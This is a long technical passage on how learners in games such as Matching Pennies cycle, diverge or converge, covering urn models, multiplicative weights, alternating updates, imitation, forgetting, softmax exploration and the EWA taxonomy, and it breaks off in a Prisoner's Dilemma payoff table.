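Under the replicator equation, the time average of a closed cycle is the equilibrium because every turn of the cycle counts equally. When the average is taken over rounds of play, later turns count far more because they contain many more rounds. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the latest small cycle contains almost all the rounds played so far, and the most recent unit of the equation's time alone contains 63 per cent of them. The average over rounds therefore lags a little behind the current state.

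For small cycles, one can calculate that the average swings 89 per cent as far as the state when the payoffs are 2 and 1. If x moves between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, its average moves between about 0.41 and 0.59. The average peaks later than x, when the total number of rounds played is 2.5 times what it was at x's peak. With payoffs of 20 and 10, the cycles are shorter, so the average covers more of each one and swings only 20 per cent as far as the state, but it still doesn't converge.

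An average that weighted round n by 1/n would count every cycle equally and converge to the equilibrium, but people normally give every round the same weight when they add up wins and losses. The frequency of heads over a million recorded rounds would depend on the phase of the cycle in which the recording stopped.

### Other ways play could end

Posch's theorem leaves open whether players in a cyclic game can fail to cycle. They seem very unlikely to settle at the mixed equilibrium, because future shocks would have to cancel the state's distance from it exactly, and a random sum that can take a continuous range of values equals any particular value with probability zero. This is a rough argument, not a proof.

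Whether players can get stuck in a corner depends on the payoffs. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 2 and 1, suppose both players keep showing heads. Player 2 loses every round and adds one heads ball each time. The urn has to grow by one ball per round, so no rescaling is necessary and the number of tails balls stays the same. If there are five, the chance of drawing one at round n is 5/n. These chances have an infinite sum, so player 2 is certain to draw tails eventually, and will then win and add more tails balls.

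If the payoffs are instead 20 and 10, Player 2 adds ten heads balls after each loss, but the urn may grow by only one ball per round, so the rescaling shrinks the number of tails balls every round. The chance of drawing tails then falls roughly as 1/n¹⁰, which has a finite sum over all rounds. If the players are at (0.9, 0.9) at round 100, there is a 15 per cent chance that they both show heads in every later round. The tenfold payoffs make the cycles fast enough to observe, but they also make it possible for the cycling to stop. Payoffs of 10.5 and 0.5 would give equally fast cycles without this risk, because the loser would add less than one ball per round.

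Hopkins and Posch report that the 1997 paper contains a general condition of this kind. In any two-by-two game, players who use Arthur's rule with ν = 1 cannot converge to an unstable corner if C is greater than every payoff, but they can if C is too small. Their example is a game in which one action always gives a payoff of 2 and the other always gives 1, whatever the opponent does. A player who starts at round 1 with equal numbers of both balls has about a 30 per cent chance of choosing the worse action in every round if C = 1/2, and no chance of doing so if C = 1.

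In a cyclic game, even if the state cannot converge to a corner, it might still approach the boundary by cycling ever closer to all four edges.

The players could still get stuck if their learning slowed down more gradually. If ν were 3/4 and C were 1, the steps would still have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one, so Posch's argument for cycling would seem to carry over. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 2 and 1, the first three small cycles would end near rounds 300, 2,800 and 11,800, counting from round 1. Successive cycles would become increasingly similar in length, and the time average would converge as long as the players kept cycling. But this urn grows by less each round, so its growth would eventually fall below any fixed payoff, and the players could get stuck in a corner however small the payoffs were.

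### Learning without rescaling

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev use a similar urn to study how people play games in experiments, but they don't rescale it, so it accumulates all the payoffs its owner has received. Hopkins and Posch rule out that players who learn this way end up at a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. They also correct the reasoning of earlier papers, including Arthur's, which relied on a theorem by Robin Pemantle. The theorem states that a random process does not settle at an unstable rest point if there is randomness in every direction there. At a corner of the square each player draws only one colour, so there is no randomness and the theorem does not apply. The earlier papers' conclusions were essentially correct, but their proofs did not work.

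Hopkins and Posch's own proof starts from the fact that balls never leave the urn. Suppose the players were converging to a corner where one of them would gain by switching. That player's urn grows by no more than the largest payoff each round, so the chance of drawing the better action in round n is at least of order 1/n, and the player draws it infinitely often. The number of balls for that action therefore grows without limit. Once there are enough of them, the reciprocal of their share no longer rises on average, so the reciprocal cannot go to infinity and the share cannot go to zero. This contradicts the assumed convergence to the corner.

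Leaving out the rescaling also changes what happens in Matching Pennies. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proves that under the Roth–Erev rule, which has no rescaling, the players' strategies converge to the equilibrium in every constant-sum two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed, whereas Posch's players can cycle forever in the same games.

The difference comes from the step sizes. Without rescaling, a player's step is 1 divided by the number of balls in that player's own urn, so a player who has won more learns more slowly. Hopkins and Posch describe this with an extra variable for each player, μ, which is n divided by the number of balls in the urn. The equations are

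dxᵢ/dt = μxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μū).

The second equation pulls μ towards 1/ū, where ū is the player's average payoff. If μ stayed exactly at that value, the first equation would be Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation, whose solutions spiral in to the equilibrium in constant-sum games.

In every quarter of the square, the losing player moves towards an even mix and the winning player moves away from it. At (0.72, 0.72), for example, player 1 wins more than half the rounds and moves further towards heads, while player 2 moves back towards one half. If recent losers have emptier urns, they move faster, so play spirals inward. The "win or learn fast" algorithm deliberately uses the same principle.

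But the effect is extremely weak. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the equations above imply that a cycle with a radius of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.19 in one turn, by the end of which the players have played about 150 million times as many rounds as at its start. Beggs's players converge and Posch's may not, but no experiment could run long enough to tell them apart by this difference. Over any number of rounds that people could play, both theorems predict nearly the same behavior, with the players going through part of one slow cycle.

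Beggs's result covers only constant-sum games. Hopkins and Posch point out that rescaling payoffs does not extend it to other cyclic games. Rescaling can turn any cyclic game into a zero-sum game without affecting the standard replicator equation, but it changes Roth–Erev learners' average payoffs, and with them the step sizes on which convergence depends. Hopkins and Posch leave unresolved whether such learners converge in a cyclic game that is not constant-sum, such as Matching Pennies with unequal prizes for heads and tails.

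## Sample size, step size and the spread of the cycles

Under the replicator equation, a state moved off its cycle does not return to it, so small pushes in the same direction add up from one cycle to the next. Learners who adjust in separate rounds produce such pushes. The direction depends on who moves when, how many people each learner observes, and whether low earners adjust faster than high earners.

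### When both players update at once

Suppose both players use exponential weights and update simultaneously once per round, each responding to the other's current probabilities. In Matching Pennies, if x and y are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads, player 1's log-odds of heads change by η(2y − 1) in a round and player 2's by η(1 − 2x). If play starts at (0.8, 0.5) with a step size η of 0.5, x stays the same in the first round because y is one half, while player 2's log-odds fall by 0.3, which takes y to 0.43. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which the replicator equation keeps constant, falls from 0.0400 to 0.0391, and then to 0.0382 in the second round. A lower product means a wider cycle. At the end of the first cycle, after about 31 rounds, x peaks at 0.94, up from 0.80 at the start.

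If we plot the two players' log-odds against each other, the closed cycles are convex loops. Each update moves the state in a straight line along the tangent to its current loop, and the tangent lies outside the loop, so every step ends on a wider one. Smaller steps overshoot by less, but a turn takes more of them. With step size η, a turn near the equilibrium takes about 4π/η rounds and multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about e^(πη/2). That factor is 2.2 for a step of 0.5, 1.17 for a step of 0.1 and 1.016 for a step of 0.01. The growth disappears only in the limit of continuous time.

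This happens in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in Matching Pennies is −½ ln(16 × the product above), so the proof and the numerical example use the same quantity. The result also holds when players use different step sizes, and extends to related learning rules and to networks of more than two players.

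Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently proved the result for constant steps of up to 1/4 with payoffs between −1 and 1, which corresponds to a step of 0.5 in Matching Pennies. In each round, the distance grows by an amount proportional, within a factor of four, to the variance of payoffs across each player's strategies. If the distance stayed bounded, the state would remain in a region away from both the edges and the equilibrium, where this variance stays above some positive number. The distance would then grow by at least a fixed amount per round, so it can't stay bounded. Cheung also showed that play doesn't settle at one edge. If the equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities keep dropping below any given level and recovering above a fixed one.

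In Matching Pennies, the spread slows as the cycles widen, because most of the growth happens when a player's log-odds pass through zero, and this happens less often in wide cycles. With a step size of 0.5, a cycle takes 31 rounds at the start and about 180 after 1,000 rounds. By then, the probability of each player's less likely side falls to about one in a billion at the extremes of the cycle.

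The time average still approaches the equilibrium, but slowly. After 1,000 rounds, the average of y can be 0.02 from one half, about seven times as far as on a closed cycle of the original size.

The outward push in a round is proportional to the square of the step. If the steps shrink like 1/n, as in Posch's urn, the pushes add up to a finite amount and the cycles stop widening. If they shrink only like 1/√n, the sum is infinite and the cycles keep widening. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), play also diverges when players draw their actions at random and learn from realised payoffs with fixed steps. The effect would be hard to see in a game between two people, because at a step of 0.1 a cycle widens by 17 per cent in one full turn of 126 rounds, and chance moves the probabilities by more than that.

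### Anticipating the opponent

Bailey and Piliouras concluded that if equilibria predict behaviour in zero-sum games, people must be using rules carefully tailored to find them. The best-known rule of this kind is optimistic exponential weights. Each player counts the latest payoff difference twice and subtracts the one before, in effect forecasting that payoffs will change as much next round as they did in the last. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) showed in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that both the current state and its time average then converge in zero-sum games.

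From (0.8, 0.5) with a step of 0.5, the optimistic players' first round is the same as before, because they have no earlier payoffs to compare. The product falls to 0.0391, then rises to 0.0399 and 0.0408. Close to the equilibrium, the optimistic rule shrinks the cycle to about 44 per cent of its size with each turn, while the ordinary rule more than doubles it.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues proved in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) that with small steps the distance from a unique interior equilibrium falls in every round, again in proportion to the variance of payoffs. Their proof covers steps of up to about 0.004 in Matching Pennies. The variance is tiny near the edges of the square, since the payoff of a player who almost always shows heads barely varies, so convergence is slow in games whose equilibrium lies near a corner. In the worst cases the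 rate contains the factor e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest equilibrium probability. This factor is about 1/7 when δ is 0.5 and about 1/22,000 when δ is 0.1.

Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no single guarantee covers the current state in all games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Yang Cai and colleagues that for any number of rounds there is a two-by-two game in which the players can still gain a substantial amount by deviating at the end. A weaker guarantee holds for every two-by-two zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. If the players start from even mixes, their possible gain from deviating is small in at least one of the first T rounds, and this gain shrinks roughly like 1/√T as T grows. They may still be far from the equilibrium, because for every T there is a game in which the two players' distances from their equilibrium probabilities add up to at least one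 third in all T rounds.

Optimism also helps fictitious play. A player's regret is the amount by which their total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) shows that in two-by-two zero-sum games with a unique interior equilibrium, the regret of optimistic fictitious play stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends the study of convergence beyond zero-sum games to harmonic games, where incentives cycle as in Matching Pennies.

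### Taking turns

The outward push also disappears if the players take turns. Hofbauer proposed a discrete version of the replicator equation in which player 1's population adjusts first and player 2's responds to the new shares:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ / x·Ay

yⱼ′ = yⱼ(Bᵀx′)ⱼ / x′·By.

All payoffs must be positive, so we add a large constant C if necessary, and the step is then of order 1/C. The only difference from the simultaneous version is that x′ replaces x in the second line. Hofbauer points out that we can equally think of one population adjusting at even times and the other at odd times, which counters the impression that Player 2 has an advantage.

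When the players update in turn, each update shifts one player's log-odds by an amount that depends only on the other's, so the area of a region in the plane of log-odds does not change. When both players update at once, the area of a small region grows in each round. Under exponential weights in Matching Pennies, the growth factor is 1 + 4η²x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing heads. At (0.8, 0.5) with a step size of 0.5, the area grows by 4 per cent per round. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) uses this kind of expansion to show that in almost all zero-sum games, exponential weights do not stay reasonably close to the equilibrium.

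The table shows the product under three versions of exponential weights, all starting from (0.8, 0.5) with a step size of 0.5. The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium.

| Round | Both at once | Taking turns | Both at once, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 |
| 2 | 0.0382 | 0.0384 | 0.0399 |
| 4 | 0.0366 | 0.0378 | 0.0417 |
| 8 | 0.0330 | 0.0405 | 0.0450 |
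| 16 | 0.0260 | 0.0384 | 0.0508 |

When the players take turns, the product swings between 0.038 and 0.042 without drifting. Multiplying it by e^(−η(2x − 1)(2y − 1)/2) gives a quantity that is almost exactly constant, at 0.0400 in every row. Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, used a corrected quantity of this kind to bound how far alternating play can drift in zero-sum games. They also connected alternation to the symplectic methods that physicists use to simulate planets and other systems that conserve energy.

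Preserving area doesn't guarantee closed curves. Hofbauer notes that maps of this type generally have chaotic regions. He was somewhat surprised that simulated paths in the battle of the sexes seemed to lie on smooth curves. He recommends the scheme for simulating the replicator equation because standard numerical solvers ignore the quantities the equation conserves.

Taking turns also improves the average strategies. Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, proved that the players' total regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T in any finite zero-sum game, if the step is of order 1/log T. What a player could gain by deviating from the average strategies therefore shrinks like (log T)/T, compared with 1/√T in the classical bound for simultaneous play. The benefit depends on smooth responses, however. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret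 Minimization?* (2026) reports that if the players take turns at fictitious play, jumping to the best reply, their regret in Matching Pennies grows at least as fast as √T from almost every start.

### Looking at more than one person

Play also moves outward when imitators adjust in rounds. Under proportional imitation with one observation, the shares follow the replicator equation in steps of size h, where h is the probability that a person can switch between rounds. Hofbauer shows in his lecture slides *Game Dynamics* that in constant-sum cyclic games, all paths that start away from the equilibrium then approach the boundary.

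Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games*, studied imitation when people observe several others in their own role. The equilibrium is still unstable in discrete time, but with samples larger than one, a rule called sequential proportional observation keeps long-run play cycling close to it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a person copies the first member of the sample with a probability equal to that member's payoff, regardless of the person's own payoff. If they don't copy the first, they consider the second in the same way, and so on. If they copy nobody, they keep their old strategy.

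Let ū be the average payoff in the population. Each observation leads to copying with probability ū, so a person reaches the second observation with probability 1 − ū and the third with probability (1 − ū)². With k observations, the share of strategy i changes by

h xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)φ(ū), where φ(ū) = 1 + (1 − ū) + … + (1 − ū)^(k − 1).

With one observation φ is 1, which gives the discrete-time replicator equation. With two it is 2 − ū, so a population with low payoffs changes faster than one with high payoffs. Schlag obtained the same factor from a different rule for two observations, under which nobody copies a person who did worse. With one observation, a rule that never lowers expected payoffs must always respond equally strongly to a given gain. With two, the response to one person can depend on how well the other did, and the best such rule responds more strongly when the other did badly.

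In Matching Pennies, this difference in speed pulls the cycles inward, as it does under the Roth–Erev rule, because the losing population moves towards an even mix faster than the winning one moves away from it. If ū₁ and ū₂ are the two populations' average payoffs, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

(2x − 1)(2y − 1)[φ(ū₂) − φ(ū₁)].

Since ū₁ − ū₂ equals (2x − 1)(2y − 1), this rate is never negative when φ decreases as payoff rises. With two observations, the rate is (2x − 1)²(2y − 1)². At (0.72, 0.72), player 1s earn 0.6 on average and player 2s earn 0.4, so the factors are 1.4 for player 1s and 1.6 for player 2s.

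Near the equilibrium this pull weakens faster than the outward push from updating in rounds. The state therefore moves outward when very close to the equilibrium and inward when further away, and ends up on a limit cycle in between. Balancing the two effects for small h gives the following distances between x and one half at the widest point of the cycle.

| People observed | φ(ū) | Distance when h = 0.01 | Distance when h = 0.001 |
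|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Grows to the boundary | Grows to the boundary |
| 2 | 2 − ū | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 3 − 3ū + ū² | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| No limit | 1/ū | 0.071 | 0.022 |

The distance is proportional to the square root of h, as Hofbauer's slides also state, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundredfold cut in h. *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games* (Hofbauer and Schlag, 1998), a discussion-paper version, states that when few people receive information between rounds, long-run play is close to the equilibrium if and only if the sample size is greater than one. Increasing the sample from one observation to two matters much more than any later increase.

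### Dividing by the average payoff

As the sample grows without limit, φ approaches 1/ū. Ania (2000), in *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, notes that the dynamics then become a discrete form of Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation, which divides growth rates by the average payoff. In continuous time there are no rounds to push the state outward, so only the inward pull remains. In Matching Pennies the logarithm of the product rises at the rate

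4(2x − 1)²(2y − 1)² / [1 − (2x − 1)²(2y − 1)²],

which is positive except when one population is evenly split. The state crosses those lines without stopping, unless it is at the equilibrium, so it spirals in from every interior starting point. A path that starts at (0.8, 0.5) returns to y = 0.5 with x at about 0.71 after one turn, 0.59 after ten and 0.53 after a hundred. The spiral slows down because the difference between the two populations' payoffs, which drives it, shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium.

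The strength of the pull also depends on the level of payoffs. Maynard Smith added a constant C to the average payoff to represent background fitness, the offspring an animal would have regardless of the game. If C is 10, the two populations' speeds differ by much less, and a small cycle shrinks about 1/21 as much per turn as it does without C. As C grows, the paths approach the closed cycles of the ordinary replicator equation. The pull's inward direction depends on low earners moving faster. Hofbauer notes that with other multipliers, almost all paths can go to the boundary instead.

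Even the payoff-divided version spirals outward if each generation is replaced all at once. Each strategy's share is then multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff, so the odds of heads are multiplied by the ratio of the heads payoff to the tails payoff. The average cancels, which removes the difference in speed that pulled the cycles inward. With payoffs of 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, the product of the four strategy shares at (0.8, 0.5) falls from 0.0400 to 0.0384 in one generation.

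## Experimentation and forgetting

Adjusting in separate rounds pushes the cycles of Matching Pennies outwards, but two common habits, experimentation and forgetting, pull them back in. A player who experiments keeps using every action, including those that have given lower payoffs. A player who forgets gives old payoffs less weight than recent ones. Forgetting affects what a player remembers, while experimentation affects how they choose given what they remember, so either can occur alone. Someone who always plays the best reply to the opponent's last move has forgotten everything before that move and never experiments. Someone who keeps a full record but sometimes tries the worse side experiments without forgetting.

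### Why both habits pull towards an even mix

Under exponential weights, a player's log-odds of heads equal the payoff sensitivity β times the lead of heads over tails in total payoff. Forgetting removes a fraction α of both totals each round. With α = 0.1 and a probability of heads x = 0.9, the log-odds are 2.20. If heads and tails then earn the same in the next round, the log-odds fall to 1.98 and x to 0.88. If they keep earning the same, x drifts back to one half because the lead of heads shrinks toward zero. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) expresses the same effect by raising each probability to the power 1 − α before applying the new payoffs, which flattens the mix.

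The usual model of experimentation is softmax choice, in which the player takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(average payoff so far/T), where T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is nearly random, and at a low one the player nearly always takes the action with the higher average payoff. The log-odds of heads equal its lead over tails in average payoff, divided by T. Since that lead cannot exceed 1 in Matching Pennies, the log-odds cannot exceed 1/T. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, the player shows each side with a probability of at least 1.8 per cent.

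Softmax choice does not by itself keep every action's probability above a fixed minimum. Exponential weights is also a softmax rule, but it uses total payoffs. The gap between two actions' totals can grow without limit, so an action's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. If the player forgets a fraction α of the totals each round, the gap can never exceed 1/α.

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, give two reasons a player might choose this way. Random shocks may change how much the player values each action at the moment of choice, or an extreme mix may take effort to carry out, since playing an action once in 999 rounds is harder than tossing a coin. Either assumption yields the softmax rule if the shocks or the costs have the right form.

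### The damped equation

Let u be player 1's log-odds of heads and v player 2's. For a forgetful player with totals, the lead of heads changes in an average round by 2y − 1 minus α times the lead. Multiplying by β gives a change in u of β(2y − 1) − αu. If one unit of time is 1/β rounds, the equations for the two players are

u′ = (2y − 1) − Tu

v′ = (1 − 2x) − Tv,

where the prime means rate of change and T = α/β.

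An experimenter who tracks average payoffs follows the same equations. If each new payoff moves the average a fraction s of the way towards that payoff, the lead in averages changes each round by s[(2y − 1) − lead]. Since u is the lead divided by the temperature T, it changes by (s/T)[(2y − 1) − Tu]. This is the equation above, with T now the temperature and a unit of time equal to T/s rounds.

Without the terms in T, these are the replicator equations in log-odds, and the state follows closed cycles. Near the equilibrium, 2y − 1 is about v/2 and 1 − 2x is about −u/2, so the equations become u′ = v/2 − Tu and v′ = −u/2 − Tv. The eigenvalues of this linear system are −T ± i/2. The imaginary part gives the rotation, which has the same period of 4π as before. The real part is negative for any positive T, so the state spirals inwards. Each turn multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by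 e^(−4πT), which is 0.88 when T is 0.01 and 0.28 when T is 0.1.

The spiral works from any interior starting point. The logarithm of the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which the replicator equation keeps constant, now changes at the rate

T[(2x − 1)u + (2y − 1)v].

Both terms are positive away from one half, because u is positive exactly when x is above one half, and likewise for v and y. The product therefore rises until it reaches its maximum at (1/2, 1/2).

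Near the equilibrium, the random mutation term ε(1 − 2x) described earlier has the same effect as setting T = 2ε. If only player 1 forgets or experiments, play still spirals in, but at half the rate, because the real part of the eigenvalues is −T/2.

### Where play comes to rest

The pull towards an even mix happens to point at the Nash equilibrium in Matching Pennies, but in other games it does not. In the version where player 1 gets 3 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, the advantage of heads for player 1 is 4y − 1, and the Nash equilibrium is (0.50, 0.25). The damped equation is at rest where 4y − 1 = Tu and 1 − 2x = Tv.

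| T | Resting point (x, y) | What heads earns player 1 above tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 0.26) | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | (0.62, 0.28) | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.34) | 0.35 |
| 1 | (0.66, 0.42) | 0.68 |

Player 1 shows heads more than half the time, as one might naively expect from the bigger prize, although in the Nash equilibrium the prize changes only player 2's behaviour. The pull towards one half stops player 2 from avoiding heads enough to make player 1 indifferent. Heads therefore still has a higher expected payoff for player 1, which keeps x above one half.

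Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium, after the work of Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. Each player responds imperfectly to the other's actual mix. As T falls to zero, the point approaches the Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Hopkins note that, unlike the Nash equilibrium, the point also depends on the scale of payoffs, because doubling a player's payoffs has the same effect as halving that player's noise.

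Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove that, in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed, learners of this kind converge to the perturbed equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the form of the noise. Convergence can fail in larger games, where some form of noise makes a given interior equilibrium unstable unless the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

### Two rival models with the same direction

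Economists have long treated reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play as competing accounts of how people learn. In stochastic fictitious play, players make a softmax choice instead of always playing a best reply as in fictitious play. The two models require quite different information. But *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) shows that if the reinforcement learner also experiments, both models move on average according to a replicator equation with an extra term for noise.

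For stochastic fictitious play in Matching Pennies, the calculation is short. Let Y be the frequency of heads that player 1 has seen so far, so that player 1's log-odds are u = (2Y − 1)/T. In round n, the frequency moves a fraction 1/n of the way towards the latest move, which is heads with probability y. On average u therefore changes by 2(y − Y)/(nT). Since 2Y − 1 equals Tu, this is

(1/nT)[(2y − 1) − Tu],

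which is the damped equation again. The belief has disappeared from the formula.

Because the two models move in the same direction, Hopkins concludes that they will often end up in the same place, and that a mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play is also locally stable under the perturbed reinforcement model. In a working-paper version, Hopkins (2000) made the stronger claim that local stability is identical in the two models.

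The models differ mainly in speed, and stochastic fictitious play is faster. In Posch's urn model with payoffs of 2 and 1, the step is 1/n, and a small cycle multiplies the number of rounds played by about 287,000. In stochastic fictitious play the step is 1/(nT), so at a temperature of T = 0.1 it is ten times as large, and a small cycle multiplies the rounds by only 3.5. This gap depends on the settings, since multiplying the urn learner's payoffs by ten would close it. How quickly behaviour changes is still the better way to tell the models apart, because where it settles helps little.

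### Q-learning and fading memories

Q-learning usually comes with softmax choice. For a game without changing situations, its estimates are the averages in the derivation above, so player 1's equation is

dx/dt = (s/T) x(1 − x)[(2y − 1) − Tu].

Bloembergen and colleagues split the right-hand side into exploitation, which is the replicator term, and exploration, which depends on entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a player's choices are spread. Softmax choice maximises average payoff plus T times the entropy of the mix, so T is the amount of average payoff a player will give up for each extra unit of entropy.

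A Q-learner updates only the action it takes, so the equation is exact only for the frequency-adjusted version, which divides the step by the action's probability. Plain Q-learning has the same resting points, since each estimate stops changing only when it equals the action's true payoff. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each action gets half of the updates, so the plain learner spirals in at half the speed. Further away, the estimate for the rarer action becomes outdated because it is updated less often.

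Bloembergen and colleagues report two independent proofs, both based on the equation, that frequency-adjusted learners converge near Nash equilibria in two-by-two games as the temperature falls.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived the same equation from a model of forgetting. Their two agents know nothing about the game and see only their own rewards. Each agent adds rewards to a memory that decays at the rate α, and chooses by softmax with sensitivity β. The agents play many rounds between updates of their choice probabilities, so each has time to sample all its actions, and the randomness averages out. A strategy's growth rate is then β times the usual replicator term plus α times Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ). That sum is large and positive for a rare strategy, so memory loss protects it.

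Sato and Crutchfield find that, in log-odds coordinates, any region of states shrinks in volume at a constant rate. When each player has two actions, this rate is the sum of the players' memory decay rates. With perfect memory the rate is zero, so the volume stays the same. Shrinking volume does not force play to settle in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, Sato and Crutchfield found limit cycles and chaos. *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games* reports that all strategies persist when memory decays, and that their shares move closer together as the decay gets faster.

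### A map of two-by-two games

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction in 1999 as a rule that contains both reinforcement and belief learning. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, worked out where it leads in two-by-two games. A player has an "attraction" to each action and chooses by softmax with sensitivity β. After a short initial phase, the attractions change in each round according to

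attraction → (1 − α) × attraction + s × w × payoff.

Here α is the forgetting rate, and w is 1 for the action taken and δ for the other one. With δ = 1 the player gives full weight to what the other action would have earned, and with δ = 0 the player ignores it, as in Cross's rule. The factor s is 1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ), where κ controls how payoffs accumulate. The attractions are totals when κ = 1, which makes s equal to 1, and averages when κ = 0, which makes s equal to α.

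With δ = 1, several familiar rules are special cases.

| Rule | α | β | κ | Path in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the last move | 1 | Infinite | Any | Cycles through the four pure profiles |
| Fictitious play | 0 | Infinite | 0 | Converges |
| Fictitious play with fading memory | Between 0 and 1 | Infinite | 0 | Never settles |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 0 | Finite | 0 | Converges |
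| Replicator equation | 0 | Near 0 | Above 0 | Closed cycles |
| Replicator equation with memory loss | Near 0 | Near 0, fixed ratio to α | Above 0 | Converges |

Fading memory spoils convergence under fictitious play but produces it under the replicator equation. Pangallo and colleagues explain the contradiction with a stability condition. For Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the equilibrium is stable if

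βs ≤ 2√(2α − α²).

The left side measures how strongly one round moves the player, and the right side grows with forgetting. The table shows the highest sensitivity β that still allows play to settle.

| Forgetting α | Totals (κ = 1) | In between (κ = 0.25) | Averages (κ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 28.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 2.68 | 8.72 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 3.02 | 5.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 2.77 | 3.46 |
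| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For a player who adds up totals, forgetting steadies play, as the damped equation predicts. It also overcomes the outward push from simultaneous rounds. At a sensitivity of 0.5, where the cycles more than double in size with each turn under perfect memory, forgetting 3.2 per cent of the totals per round is enough to stop the growth. For a player who keeps averages, α is the weight of the newest payoff, so more forgetting means a stronger reaction to the last round and less stable play. For players between these two types, the effect changes sign exactly where α equals κ.

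The averages column also gives the lowest temperature T at which the equilibrium is stable for a Q-learner with a fixed step, since β is 1/T for such a learner. If each new payoff gets a weight of 10 per cent, that temperature is about 0.115.

In games with a strict equilibrium, if players never forget and give forgone payoffs full weight, any pure profile where play settles is a Nash equilibrium. If players forget at all and choose by total payoffs, play can no longer settle at a pure profile, and the resting point moves inside the square. This point is near the Nash equilibrium when α/β is small compared with the payoffs and near an even mix when α/β is large.

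Forgetting can keep players from settling on a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 6 each for coordinating on one action, 1 each for coordinating on the other and 0 otherwise. Coordinating on the worse action is a strict equilibrium, and under the replicator equation players who start near it stay there. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) shows that with α/β = 1 the only resting point is near the better equilibrium.

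Underweighting forgone payoffs takes players further from Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players with perfect memory cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earning 3, when defecting would have earned 5. They weight the forgone 5 by δ, so if δ is below 0.6, cooperation looks better to both and is stable. Underweighting can also keep the loser in Matching Pennies from switching sides. If winning pays 2 and losing pays 1, a player who keeps losing values the other side at 2δ, which is less than 1 whenever δ is below one half.

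Limit cycles and chaos appear in cyclic games when the sensitivity (β) is above the threshold. Players with long memories (α = 0.01) stay on one action for many rounds and then switch abruptly if β is 0.5, while a β of 0.1 gives smoother waves. Players with short memories (α = 0.7) and a β of 1 change their strategies frequently. Pangallo and colleagues demonstrate chaos in a lopsided game where player 1 pays player 2 when the coins match, 11.8 for heads and 1.8 for tails, and nobody pays otherwise. With α = 0.2, play settles at a resting point if β is 0.1 but is chaotic if β is 1, so tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths are unrelated. Chaos is therefore possible in a simple game, but it requires players to react extremely strongly to payoffs, since with a β of 1 a single round of this game can shift a player's log-odds by more than 11.

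Most of these results assume that players meet infinitely many times between updates, so they know each other's exact mixed strategy. When Pangallo and colleagues let players update after every move, the chaotic paths looked much the same, but players who should have settled in the middle of the square kept fluctuating around it.

### Small samples that keep cycles going

Fluctuations of this kind can look like real cycles. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) studied two players who repeatedly play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They choose among three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat's payoff is reduced slightly because the strategy is more complex. The row player's average payoffs per round are as follows.

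| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
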